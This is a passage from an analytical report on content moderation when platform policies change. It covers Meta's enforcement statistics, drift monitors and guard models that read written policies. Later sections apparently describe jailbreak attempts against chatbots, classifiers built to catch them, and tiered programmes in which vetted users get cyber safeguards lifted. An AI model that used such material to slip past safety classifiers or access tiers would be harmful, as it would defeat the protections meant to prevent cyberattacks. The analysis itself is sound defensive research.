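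From the third quarter, Meta also published its *precision*, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram worldwide, so about one removal in ten was still wrong. If the share of removals that were mistakes fell from 15% to 10% in the United States, a 75% drop in the number of mistakes would also require about 62% fewer removals. This estimate is rough because the figures cover different regions, but it suggests that mistakes fell more because Meta removed less content than because it judged content better.

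The precision figure depends on the rules. As Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains, reviewers take a sample of removed content and label it according to Meta's policies. Removing a post that called gay people mentally ill counted as correct in December 2024 and would count as a mistake a month later. The figure also leaves out everything the platform failed to remove, so a platform that removed only a hundred obvious threats a year would have nearly perfect precision.

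### Prevalence when the definition changes

Meta's measure of what it leaves up is *prevalence*, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Facebook (2019), in an explanation of the method, describes taking a sample of the content people saw and labelling how much of it should not have been there. In the notation used so far,

prevalence = Σ v(x) · η(x),

where v(x) is the share of views that content x receives. A rule that allows more lowers η, so prevalence falls at once even if everybody sees exactly the same posts.

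In an invented example, 10 of every 10,000 views in December show prohibited content, and the new rules allow 4 of those 10. Prevalence immediately falls to 6. Laxer enforcement then raises views of the newly allowed content from 4 to 8 and views of the still-prohibited content from 6 to 9. The platform reports a decrease from 10 to 9, although under the old rules it would have reported an increase from 10 to 17.

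A Meta spokesperson said the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase in 2025. That may well be true under the new definition, but it does not show whether users saw more of the content that the old rules prohibited. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, makes a similar objection to the first-quarter figures.

Categories that the hateful-conduct rewrite did not cover are better evidence about enforcement. In the first quarter, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, and that of bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a spike in March, and the rise in violent content partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. Violent content rose again in the second quarter, and Meta gave the same efforts as the reason. A higher threshold usually has this effect, because it reduces false alarms but increases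 misses.

Later figures have a further problem, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and the 2025 reports acknowledge.

| Period | Reported change in prevalence | Change in measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | Nudity up on Instagram | Better detection of violations in the sample; no real increase in views |
| Q3 2025 | Nudity and violent content up on both platforms, bullying up on Facebook | New reviewer training and workflows, which caused most of the increase |
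| Q4 2025 | Nudity up on Instagram | New reviewer training and workflows |
| 2026 | See below | AI tools help to measure prevalence |

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the end of June 2026. Prevalence was steady in most categories, but nudity fell on Facebook and violent content rose on both platforms. Meta attributes the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement, and the rise to real-world events. Both explanations are plausible, but a graph from 2024 to 2026 would combine figures produced under different rules, with differently trained reviewers, and most recently with AI tools. Meta could make the figures comparable by labelling one sample of views each quarter under both the December 2024 rules and the current ones.

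### Judging both periods by the same rules

WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* (2026) describes a study in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate kept the definition of harm fixed. Its researchers collected nearly 8 million comments on the Facebook posts of 100 members of the US House of Representatives, from the six months before and the six months after the change, and had an AI system apply Meta's current policies to both periods.

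| Type of comment | Before | After | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 |

Since both columns use the same definition, the new labels cannot have directly caused the increase. Violent threats, which fall under a separate policy, rose by almost the same factor as hateful comments. The count also excludes content newly allowed by the January rewrite, so it probably understates the increase under the old rules.

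The study still doesn't show how much more abuse people wrote. The researchers could count only comments that were online when they collected them, so weaker enforcement would raise the count even if users behaved as before. The counts are also totals rather than shares, and the second period began as a new administration took office. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* adds that the researchers mention greater exposure to political content, and that their AI labels were about 79% accurate in a manual check. Many of the comments cited in the report disappeared from Facebook shortly before publication, after WIRED had sent Meta a list. This suggests that they broke the current rules and enforcement had missed them.

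A smaller count supports the same conclusion. The Jerusalem Post reports that antisemitic comments aimed at Jewish members of Congress rose from 6.5 a day before 4 February 2025 to nearly 30 a day afterwards. The increase came four weeks after Meta rewrote its rules, which fits a change in enforcement or politics better than a change in their wording.

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked for evidence that only Meta can provide. According to SMEX, the Board called on Meta to assess how the new hateful-conduct rules affect human rights, particularly those of LGBTQIA+ people, immigrants and people in Global Majority countries, and to publish updates every six months.

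### Users change what they post

The mix of posts soon shifts after a rule change. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* presents a survey by three campaign groups, one of which concluded that people were censoring themselves. One respondent was moving to Bluesky and Substack. The groups were petitioning Meta to reverse the change, and a survey of feelings can't show how many posts disappeared, but self-censorship is what one would expect, because people who feel attacked post less. People who see an insult stay up may also try it themselves. The written rule probably matters less than what users see around them. Among users who took Meta's course for first-time offenders in early 2025, nearly half of those who responded had not known the rule they broke.

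This movement can change posteriors again. Take again the slur that is harmful 95% of the time from outsiders and 5% from members of the group, and suppose each group writes half of the posts that contain it, for a posterior of .50. If half of the members' posts disappear, outsiders write two-thirds of the remainder, and the posterior becomes

2/3 × .95 + 1/3 × .05 = .65.

The best verdict is now to remove the post, even though the rule on slurs hasn't changed and the new policy is more permissive overall. A moderation team that chose its correction features only from the change log would miss this.

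Theorems that assume a fixed mix of posts, such as Wang and Ning's, therefore describe the first days after a rule change better than the months that follow. A labelled sample from January 2025 represents that month's posts well, but by summer the platform needs new posts in the sample as well as new labels.

### Retraining from 61 examples

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta collects new labels. Policy staff label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Each round of corrections adds several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the cost at least tenfold.

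The researchers, all at Meta, looked for a way to train a classifier on the first few hundred examples. They gave a language model the policy, the post and details of the account, and had it reason before reaching a verdict. In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce example answers. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers to each case, a program scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. When the score depended only on the verdict and the format, the model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The final score gave equal weight to the verdict, the format, the length of the reasoning and how well the reasoning followed the policy.

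They tested this on three unnamed tasks from Meta's own platforms, each a yes-or-no question about a violation. Reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often did as well as supervised training on tens of thousands. The claimed tenfold saving is based on this result.

The hundredfold figure comes from choosing which examples to train on. For one task, the researchers had a model answer each of 677 cases six times and kept the 61 on which its answers disagreed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of .88, compared with .87 for all 677. A platform could make the same selection before paying for any labels, because checking whether a model's answers disagree doesn't require them. However, the hundredfold saving combines two comparisons made with different models, and the sizes given for the easy, hard and disputed groups add up to 703 instead of 677.

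Liu and colleagues did not test a change of policy. In each task, the training and test labels followed the same rules, so the result with 61 examples shows only how few examples a model may need to learn a policy. Another result suggests that unlearning one may be harder. After supervised training on tens of thousands of examples, reinforcement learning added little, which the researchers attribute to the model being anchored to the patterns it had learned. Starting again from a general-purpose model may therefore be better than retraining a classifier trained on years of old labels.

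The method also makes thresholds harder to use. The model's reasoning usually determines the verdict before the model gives it, so most scores are close to 0 or 1 and raising the threshold from .50 to .90 changes little. On one task, with the threshold set so that 90% of flagged posts were violations, the model found only 5% of all violations. It found 59% when it gave a first verdict, answered some specific questions and then gave a second verdict. A platform that wants to require more confidence before removing a post needs scores that vary with the model's confidence.

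### Drift monitors

Retraining also requires knowing when the old classifier has gone out of date. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes five monitors for this. They track changes in the text as a whole, harm involving identity groups, the model's uncertainty, the risk of toxic content and the risk that the model misses it. An alarm triggers retraining on a selection of likely misses, high-risk posts about identity groups, likely false positives and borderline cases.

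On later comments from Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, this raised the share of toxic comments that the classifier found from 84.5% to 87.8%. For a classifier moved from Jigsaw's data to DynaHate, a collection of texts that people wrote to fool classifiers, the share rose from 71.1% to 85.2%. The drop in missed toxic texts equaled 7.8% of all test texts, which implies that about 55% of the test texts were toxic. On a platform where 0.1% of posts break the rules, the same improvement would catch about 1.4 more violations in every 10,000 posts.

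DriftGuard is a sensible response to new slang and new targets, because these show up in the posts. Without fresh labels, none of the five monitors could have detected the rule change on 7 January 2025, because the posts had not yet changed. They might have raised an alarm weeks later, when users had begun to post differently. If the platform then retrained on labels from before the change, it would teach the classifier the old rule again.

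Monitoring is more useful for unannounced changes, such as the new reviewer training that moved Meta's prevalence figures, than for a policy rewrite that Meta made itself. A fixed set of old posts can reveal unannounced changes, as it can reveal updates to Perspective, if the platform's current reviewers relabel it every month without seeing the earlier labels. Any shift in the labels larger than the reviewers' usual inconsistency is then a change in how they judge. If the set contained 50 posts calling gay people mentally ill, a drop in the posterior from .90 to .05 would reduce the number labelled as violations from about 45 to two or three. The set has to include enough posts of each kind to show such a shift.

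## Guard models that read the policy

Most of the methods so far start from a single classification rule and try to keep as much of it as possible in the new setting. A classifier trained on verdicts from before Meta's rewrite can't take the new policy text into account, however clear it is, until somebody supplies new labels. A developer can avoid this by giving the classifier each post along with a description of where it appeared, such as the platform's written rules. The classifier can then give the same post different verdicts on different platforms.

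### What a description of the setting is worth

In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu and colleagues calculate how much such a description can help. They imagine a population of settings. The developer has labelled posts from some of them, but only a description of the target, another setting from the same population. A *pooled* classifier ignores the descriptions and learns one rule for all settings. An *informed* classifier learns a rule that depends on both the post and the description.

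The result uses two quantities. The confidence margin γ is the smallest gap, over all posts and descriptions, between the probabilities of the most likely label and the runner-up. The disagreement probability ε is the chance that the optimal verdicts on a random post differ between two descriptions drawn at random. The theorem is that

(lowest pooled error) − (lowest informed error) ≥ γ · ε / 2.

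To prove this, suppose that a share π of settings agrees with the pooled verdict on some post. The pooled rule is wrong in the remaining 1 − π. Two random settings disagree with probability at most 1 − π² = (1 + π)(1 − π) ≤ 2(1 − π). The pooled rule is therefore wrong at least half as often as two settings disagree, and each wrong verdict raises the error probability by at least γ.

Suppose a post is equally likely to come from the news site or the community forum. Without the site as an input, a classifier can do no better than average the two posteriors, which gives .035 for ordinary disagreement, .40 for swearing, .50 for reclaimed slurs, .525 for coded attacks and .95 for threats. This pooled rule misclassifies 29.2% of posts. A classifier given the site can apply that site's optimal rule. It misclassifies 18% of posts on one site and 12.4% on the other, for an average of 15.2%, which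 is 14 percentage points lower than the pooled rule.

The theorem guarantees only 6 of them. The smallest margin is .40, for swearing and coded attacks on the news site. The sites disagree on three of the five kinds, and two random draws pick different sites half the time, so ε = .6 × .5 = .30 and the bound is .40 × .30 / 2 = .06. The actual gain is larger mainly because the pooled rule gives the wrong verdict on 30% of posts, twice the minimum used in the proof.

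This is compatible with the impossibility results for unlabelled posts, because forums A and B could have different written rules even though their posts are identical. If both forums say only that they prohibit hate and harassment, the descriptions don't help tell them apart. With the two forums equally common, the best informed rule would err on 31.4% of posts, compared with 12.4% for someone who knew which forum it was. Zhu and colleagues bound this remaining gap in the same way as the first one.

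The theorem compares the best possible rules but doesn't show how a developer would learn the informed rule. With labels from only two sites, a description does little more than identify the site. To predict verdicts on a third site, the classifier must be trained on enough sites to learn how differences in the description relate to differences in the verdicts.

### Rater profiles, product reviews and sketches

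In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, adding the rater's profile raised accuracy most for sentences about age, from 49.1% to 90.5%. The profile's twelve entries are age, race, whether the rater is Hispanic, where the rater grew up, where the rater lives now, region, income, education, employment, living situation, politics and gender. Together they are probably enough to single out most of the 1,481 raters in the training data. The test labels come from 878 raters, and Zhu and colleagues do not state whether they are among the 1,481. If they are, the model may have used the profiles to identify particular people and learned how each of them rates. That would be useful to a site with a stable team of moderators, but it would not show that a profile helps with a new rater.

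The researchers also froze the language model and trained only a small classifier on its output. Adding the profile improved results by less than one point when that classifier was linear, but by 23 to 30 points when it was a small neural network. A linear classifier can learn only that some raters are more positive than others about everything, much like the single intercept in Maity and colleagues' correction. The network can also learn that a rater reads certain sentences differently. Raters' overall strictness therefore explains very little of the disagreement, but the test can't separate the habits of groups from those of individuals.

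The experiment with product reviews is cleaner because none of the 1,334 test reviewers appear in the training data. The model had to predict a review's star rating from its text, and it got 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings, as a description of the reviewer. This description raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%, a gain hardly larger than the baseline's variation between runs (1.1 points). The description could also add less here, because reviewers write to explain their own rating and the text already reveals most of it, whereas the raters in the first experiment judged sentences that other people had written.

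The third experiment used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The same classification rule is correct for every style, so in theory a description such as "a pencil sketch" cannot lower the best possible error. Across nine image models, adding the description raised accuracy by between 0 and 2.7 points, with no gain for the strongest model. Zhu and colleagues attribute such gains to the limits of a simple classifier, which can use the description as a shortcut.

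### From fixed categories to written policies

A moderation team's policy already describes its setting, but early guard models could not use it. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of OpenAI's moderation service. The model has eight fixed outputs: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, and severe forms of the first three. "I will kill you" counts as violence, although the researchers note that it may be acceptable in fiction. A site for novelists could raise the threshold for violence, but it could not tell the model to make an exception for fiction.

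OpenAI's comparison of its model with Perspective API shows how much the choice of categories matters, because each classifier did better on data labelled by the definitions it had learned. Scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On posts labelled by OpenAI's annotators, OpenAI's model scored .80 for hate and Perspective scored .69. On Jigsaw's test comments, Perspective was ahead in four of five categories, even though OpenAI had trained its model on some of Jigsaw's data. For threats, Perspective scored .75 and OpenAI's model scored .61.

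Moving to a new set of categories also took a lot of labelled data. A version trained on public data scored .42 for hate and .06 for self-harm on OpenAI's own traffic. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised these scores to .55 and .09. They reached .84 and .62 only after the researchers added 60,000 labelled examples of that traffic. Some of this gain comes from training on the right kind of text rather than the right definitions, since prompts to a language model are usually much longer than tweets.

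*Llama Guard* (2023), the paper on Meta's model of that name, explains that an operator with different guidelines can write the names and descriptions of its own categories into the prompt, optionally with two to four examples of each, including harmless posts that look harmful. This doesn't permanently change the model, so the operator can use different categories from one request to the next. It is doubtful how far this works in practice. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares guard models and lists Llama Guard as having fixed categories. An operator can exempt one of them, but structural changes require retraining.

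Newer guard models are built to accept any policy. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025 with open weights and in two sizes, 20 and 120 billion parameters, according to *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026). *CourtGuard* (2026) tests gpt-oss-safeguard with the policy in the developer message and the material to judge in the user message. The model reasons about the case before giving its verdict. *SafePyramid* (2026) shows that DynaGuard, another such model, receives a numbered list of rules and a transcript and answers "pass" or "fail". *RePolicy* (2026) also lists IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, which judges text by criteria the operator supplies.

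*AdaGuard* (2026) defines a policy most explicitly, as an ordered list of rules whose labels have no meaning outside that list. Rule 3 can be about weapons for one customer and medical advice for the next. The policy goes into the trusted part of the prompt and the conversation into a separate, untrusted part, presumably so that a user can't change the verdict by typing in a rule. The 4-billion-parameter version was right on 89.3% of cases in one benchmark of user-defined policies and 71.8% in another, so a single benchmark score is a poor guide to how well such a model will handle a new policy.

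### Teaching a model to follow the text

Putting a policy into the prompt doesn't ensure that the model uses it. If nearly every weapon in the training data is labeled "unsafe", the model can learn to flag weapons regardless of the policy. The remedy is to train on cases where the same content has different labels under different policies.

*SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a guard model of that name for text and images, trained on about 3.1 million examples. Some examples included the full policy, while others included a few rules, a single rule or a reworded summary. The developers also edited the rules, for example by adding an exemption or widening a ban, and relabelled the example each time, so an image that was unsafe under the original rule could become safe, or the reverse. They used other language models to write and check most of these labels. On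 a set of human-labelled examples, those models agreed with people on more than 90% of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts.

SingGuard can answer at once or go through the rules one by one, recording whether each applies and whether the content breaks it. The developers worried that after an initial "safe" or "unsafe" the model would merely justify its first answer, so in the final stage of training they rewarded it for the verdict it reached after reasoning and excluded that first word from the update. In a hybrid mode, the model reasons only when it is not confident in its quick answer.

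### The same image under different rules

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether a model follows the policy. Its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 2,000 cases that use 265 images. Each image appears with seven or eight different sets of rules on average, and all but three of the images are allowed under some sets and prohibited under others.

The policies cover seven kinds of risk, such as nudity, violence, privacy and regulated goods. Each risk has several versions of its policy, 28 in all, for settings such as a social network, a school, a news archive or a lingerie shop. A photo of someone in a bikini passes under the social network's and the shop's policies but fails under a strict family policy. Every prompt contains one policy for each risk, and the correct answer is to block the image if any of the seven prohibits it.

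To label the 2,000 cases, three vision-language models first answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or has a medical purpose, and the majority answer was kept. A short program for each policy then turned these facts into a verdict. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the facts. People who judged the cases without seeing the labels agreed with them 88% of the time in one half of the benchmark and 90% in the other, so a model that follows the policies as well as these people did would score about 89%.

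Since half the answers are "block", a model that always blocks gets 50% right. The *Policy Shift Score* is harder to inflate. It pairs cases that have the same image and kind of risk but opposite correct verdicts, and counts a pair only if the model gets both right. Song and colleagues compute the share of correct pairs for each combination of image and risk, then average these shares. A model that ignores the policy scores 0, and tossing a coin for each verdict would get 25% of pairs right.

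The table shows the results in percent. PolicyShiftGuard is the researchers' own model. Its training data included 16 of the 28 policies, paired with different images, but not the other 12.

| Model | Accuracy | Shift score, 16 policies | Shift score, 12 new policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
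| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 32.1 | 22.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 25.7 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| People | 89.0 | – | – |

Of the 19 existing models and settings in the full comparison, 15 had an average shift score below 25, the score expected from flipping a coin. All six specialised guard models were among them. They mostly gave the same answer under both policies, so they got one case of each pair right and the other wrong. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering did better. Reasoning raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 18.6 to 29.8, but increased its time per image from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds. The general-purpose models tested are no longer the newest, and their successors may do better.

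Song and colleagues consider the F1 scores of several guard models respectable and their shift scores very low, and conclude that recognising risky images is a different skill from following a policy. But all six guard models had an F1 below 60, which is worse than the 66.7 from blocking everything in this benchmark.

These figures are a poor guide to error rates on a live platform, because the benchmark consists of images whose verdict depends on the policy. Such images correspond to the disagreement region between two settings. A live platform also carries images like holiday snapshots of mountains, which are acceptable almost everywhere and which any of these models would probably pass.

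### What training on pairs gains

PolicyShiftGuard starts from Qwen2.5-VL, whose shift score is close to zero, and learns in two stages. The first uses 3,000 examples with complete sets of rules, in random order and under random names, so that the model cannot rely on a rule's position. The second uses 1,908 pairs. In each, the image and the kind of risk stay the same, while one policy blocks the image and the other allows it. If s₁ is the model's score for "block" under the blocking policy and s₀ its score under the allowing policy, training adds the penalty

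max(0, m − (s₁ − s₀)),

which disappears only when the policy moves the score by at least the margin m. An ordinary loss rewards the correct answer to each prompt separately. This one rewards the model for responding to the change of rules.

Song and colleagues report that the penalty raised the average F1 of the 7-billion-parameter model from 59.2 to 76.9. Both scores come after a second stage of training on the same pairs, one without the penalty and one with it. The model had already scored 72.9 after the first stage, so the second stage lowered F1 without the penalty and added 4 points with it. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the second stage with the penalty added less than one point.

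The larger benefit was for new policies. In the second stage, the 7-billion-parameter model's shift score rose from 57.5 to 70.4 on the 12 policies it had not seen, but fell from 83.1 to 73.8 on the 16 familiar ones. An operator whose rules never change would be better off stopping after the first stage.

Even after both stages, the model was right on only 69.9% of cases with new policies, compared with 86.3% for familiar ones. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training for the benchmark, was right on 78.3% of the new-policy cases. PolicyShiftGuard has the higher shift score on those cases, probably because that score weights every combination of image and risk equally, so a few combinations with many cases can lower accuracy without changing the score much. The 12 new policies also cover the same seven risks as the old ones, refer to the same facts about an image and follow the same layout,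 with a list of what to block and a list of what to allow. Another company's policy may differ in all three respects.

### A built-in idea of harm

Piao and colleagues tested the same ability with SafeEditBench. They used an image editor to remove only the offending part from each of about 60 harmful images, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators then labeled both versions of each image under five policies, from L1, which permits nearly all expression, to L5, which prohibits even a kiss.

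Under L1, the annotators labelled every image safe. Qwen2.5-VL-7B agreed on 47% of the images and QwenGuard-7B, a specialised guard model, on 16%. Piao and colleagues attribute such failures to the models' built-in safety standards, which override the written rules. This explanation is probably right for many images, but L1 makes an exception for speech that breaks other policies, such as incitement to violence. A model that flagged an image for that reason may have followed the policy more closely than its score suggests.

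They also observe that models do well under conventional policies and badly under strange ones. The figures don't quite fit, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an F1 of .37 under L3, which they call conventional, and .70 under L5, which they call strange. The share of prohibited images explains the pattern better. Under L5, 59% of images break the rules, so a model that flagged everything would have an F1 of .74. GLM-4V-9B scored .73 there and got every image wrong under L1, almost exactly as if it had flagged every image under both policies. Llama Guard had a perfect score under L1 and 0 under L5, as if it had flagged none. One would expect both results from models that ignore the policy.

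Training on a single policy can make this worse. When Piao and colleagues used supervised training under L1, the model learned to call every image safe and scored 0 under the other four policies. QwenGuard-7B, which others had trained on a fixed policy, scored 84.6 on the benchmark paired with its training data but 32.8 on SafeEditBench, where the general model without guard training scored 48.7. QwenGuard-7B had also partly lost the ability to follow instructions, and it answered a multiple-choice question about cars in a street with a safety report.

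Piao and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning instead, which avoided these side effects but taught the model little. After reinforcement learning under L1, where "safe" is always correct, the model gave that answer for 50% of images, up from 47%. Their guard model scored 45.6 on SafeEditBench overall, below the untrained model's 48.7. Additional training on edited images raised its score to 49.4. PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored 61.7 on the same benchmark in Song and colleagues' tests. This is the best evidence that training on many policies carries over to others, since different researchers wrote the benchmark's policies and people supplied the labels. The size of the gain is uncertain, though, because the benchmark has so few images.

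*SingGuard* shows which kind of rule change is harder, using a test with 500 cases of each of four types. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Verdict under the default rules → the new rules | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe → unsafe | 52.4 | 75.8 |
| Safe → safe | 94.4 | 91.6 |
| Unsafe → safe | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Safe → unsafe | 38.0 | 57.0 |
| Average | 64.7 | 74.2 |

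Training helped SingGuard enforce new bans, although it still missed 43% of the content that only the new rules prohibit. Training did not help with newly permitted content, where SingGuard did slightly worse than the general-purpose model. SingGuard caught 21 points more of the prohibited content than that model and flagged only 2 points more of the permitted content, so it isn't simply stricter overall. But a platform that relaxes its rules, as Meta did, would have gained nothing on the posts it had just decided to allow.

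Reasoning improved SingGuard's results but worsened PolicyShiftGuard's. Going through the rules raised SingGuard's average from 72.0% to 74.2% but took 7.3 seconds per case instead of 0.4. The hybrid mode reached 73.8% in 0.7 seconds. In PolicyShiftGuard, written reasoning lowered the average F1 from 76.9 to 64.6. One possible reason is that SingGuard was trained on more than a million worked examples of checking rules one by one, while PolicyShiftGuard was trained on 3,000 and then given a round of reinforcement learning.

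### Cases the policy doesn't settle

Even a model that follows a policy perfectly can't settle a case if the policy's rules conflict. The social network policy in PolicyShiftBench, for example, prohibits exposed genitals except in art, sport or cultural customs, but it also lists medical and educational content as allowed. An anatomical drawing of genitals fits both the prohibition and the allowance. The program that computes the labels has no medical exception, so it blocks the drawing. A model that allows the drawing is marked wrong, although many careful readers would allow it too. Some of the disagreement between people and the labels may come from conflicts like this.

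Human annotators have the same difficulty. Markov and colleagues found that when instructions were imprecise, annotators relied on their own judgment and labeled inconsistently. The researchers met regularly to discuss disputed cases, and after each meeting they added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions. A guard model given only the published policy lacks what such meetings settled. *SingGuard* lists ambiguous, incomplete and conflicting rules as a remaining cause of inconsistent verdicts.

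A moderation team can reduce the problem by giving the model the same document its moderators use, including the worked examples. An outsider who gave a guard model only Meta's public summary would be testing a different policy from the one Meta enforces. If moderators don't follow the document, a model that applies it will disagree with them. This may have happened in the tests with hate-speech definitions.

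Some rules also depend on facts outside the content, such as who wrote a slur. Similarly, a request to a chatbot can be acceptable from one person and dangerous from another.

### Labels for checking

An operator can deploy a policy-reading model without any labels from the target, but needs some to find out whether it works. The benchmark scores can't show this because they vary so much from one policy to the next.

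For a rule change, the most informative posts to label are those whose verdict should change. To find them, someone has to read the list of changes and search for posts that each one affects. Running the model under the old and new policies and comparing its answers would miss the posts where the answer should have changed but didn't, which is the most common failure in PolicyShiftBench. If the model is right on 70% of the affected posts, a sample of 100 will estimate that accuracy to within about 9 percentage points either way.

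The operator also needs a labeled sample of ordinary posts to measure false alarms. SingGuard wrongly flagged 8.4% of the content that was safe under both the old and the new rules. At that rate, on a platform where 1% of posts break the rules, only about one flag in nine would be correct even if SingGuard caught every violation. The real figure may well be better, because the test cases are harder than everyday posts, but measuring it requires labels from the platform.

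Finding violations among ordinary posts takes more effort. In OpenAI's traffic, only 0.017% of sampled prompts contained hateful threats, so 10,000 random prompts would include about two. Markov and colleagues instead chose prompts that their classifier scored high or near 0.5, along with some random ones. About 40% of the prompts they selected broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of random prompts.

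The operator can use the same labels to correct the model. If the guard model consistently misjudges one kind of post, the operator can adjust the model's score with an indicator for that kind, as in Maity and colleagues' method, provided the score isn't always close to 0 or 1. The operator can also often fix the mistake by adding a sentence or an example to the policy, which is easier than retraining. But a policy rewritten until it fits 100 labelled posts will work better on those posts than on new ones, so the operator has to set some labels aside for the final check.

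## Detecting misuse when the user and the model decide what is harmful

Companies that run AI models screen requests for misuse, meaning attempts to use a model for harm, such as breaking into a computer network. The words of a request often aren't enough to identify misuse. Text that would be harmless as a forum post can be an instruction when someone sends it to a chatbot. A request for attack code may come from a hospital's security team or from someone who wants to break into the hospital's network. The potential harm also depends on the model, which may be too weak to help an attacker or able to carry out the whole attack.

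### From social media posts to chatbot requests

In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested existing toxicity classifiers on about 10,000 requests that people had sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. They based their labels on OLID's definitions, which were written for tweets. About 7% of the requests were toxic. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective API caught 2.7% of the toxic requests, and OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7%. Most of what the two services flagged was toxic, so their main error was failing to flag toxic requests.

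Perspective would have caught more toxic requests with a lower threshold. In a trial sample, a threshold of about .04 missed only 1 of 48 toxic requests. But it would flag nearly 40% of all requests, and fewer than one in five flagged requests would be toxic. As with posts, ranking requests by score can guide human review but not automatic blocking.

The researchers also trained the same small language model on several datasets and tested it on Vicuna's traffic. Training on Jigsaw's comments gave an F1 of .28. The best outside dataset was ConvAbuse, which contains abuse aimed at conversational systems, and it gave .52. Mixing it with five other outside datasets lowered this to .43. Training on about 5,000 requests from Vicuna's own traffic gave .72.

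Much of this gap is probably covariate shift, because people post opinions on social media but send chatbots questions and instructions. Some of it looks like posterior drift. In 1.75% of the requests, users tried to trick the chatbot into producing toxic text, often with wording that looks harmless. The same wording might pass as fiction on a forum. The model trained on Jigsaw's comments caught 4.7% of these *jailbreaks*, and the one trained on Vicuna's requests caught 83.5%.

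Developers now build classifiers specifically for requests to AI models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports an outside test of Fable 5, which has such classifiers. The model complied with none of the harmful single requests about cyberattacks, whether or not they used one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. This result measures only how often harmful requests succeed, and Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers also catch harmless ones.

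### The same request from a vetted defender

A security team may write code that exploits a software flaw to show that the flaw is dangerous, and an attacker needs the same code. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" for this reason, and says that the company's generally available models block most cyber work.

Anthropic first handled the problem by restricting access to a whole model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that in April the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. Its intended uses included finding flaws in their own software and penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an expansion to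 about 150 more organisations.

A week later Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5 was for everyone and had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Mythos 5 was for vetted organisations and lacked the cyber classifiers. Any difference in how the two handled a cyber request therefore came from the safeguards, which Anthropic had set according to who was asking. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

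In OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, the requests a model will fulfill depend on the user's level of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples. By default, GPT-5.5 refused to write working attack code for a published flaw. For a vetted user, it wrote the code and a vulnerable test server, but refused the next request, which was to run the attack on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group of partners, complied with that request. OpenAI trained that version mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable. The company chose these examples to illustrate its policy, so they don't show how consistently the models follow it.

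By December 2026, Anthropic had three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, developing attack code | Organisations | Up to 75 |
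| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 |

Some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain prohibited in every tier. Approval covers work only on an organisation's own systems, so the organisation has to apply separately before doing the same work for a customer.

### Two verdicts for posteriors far below one half

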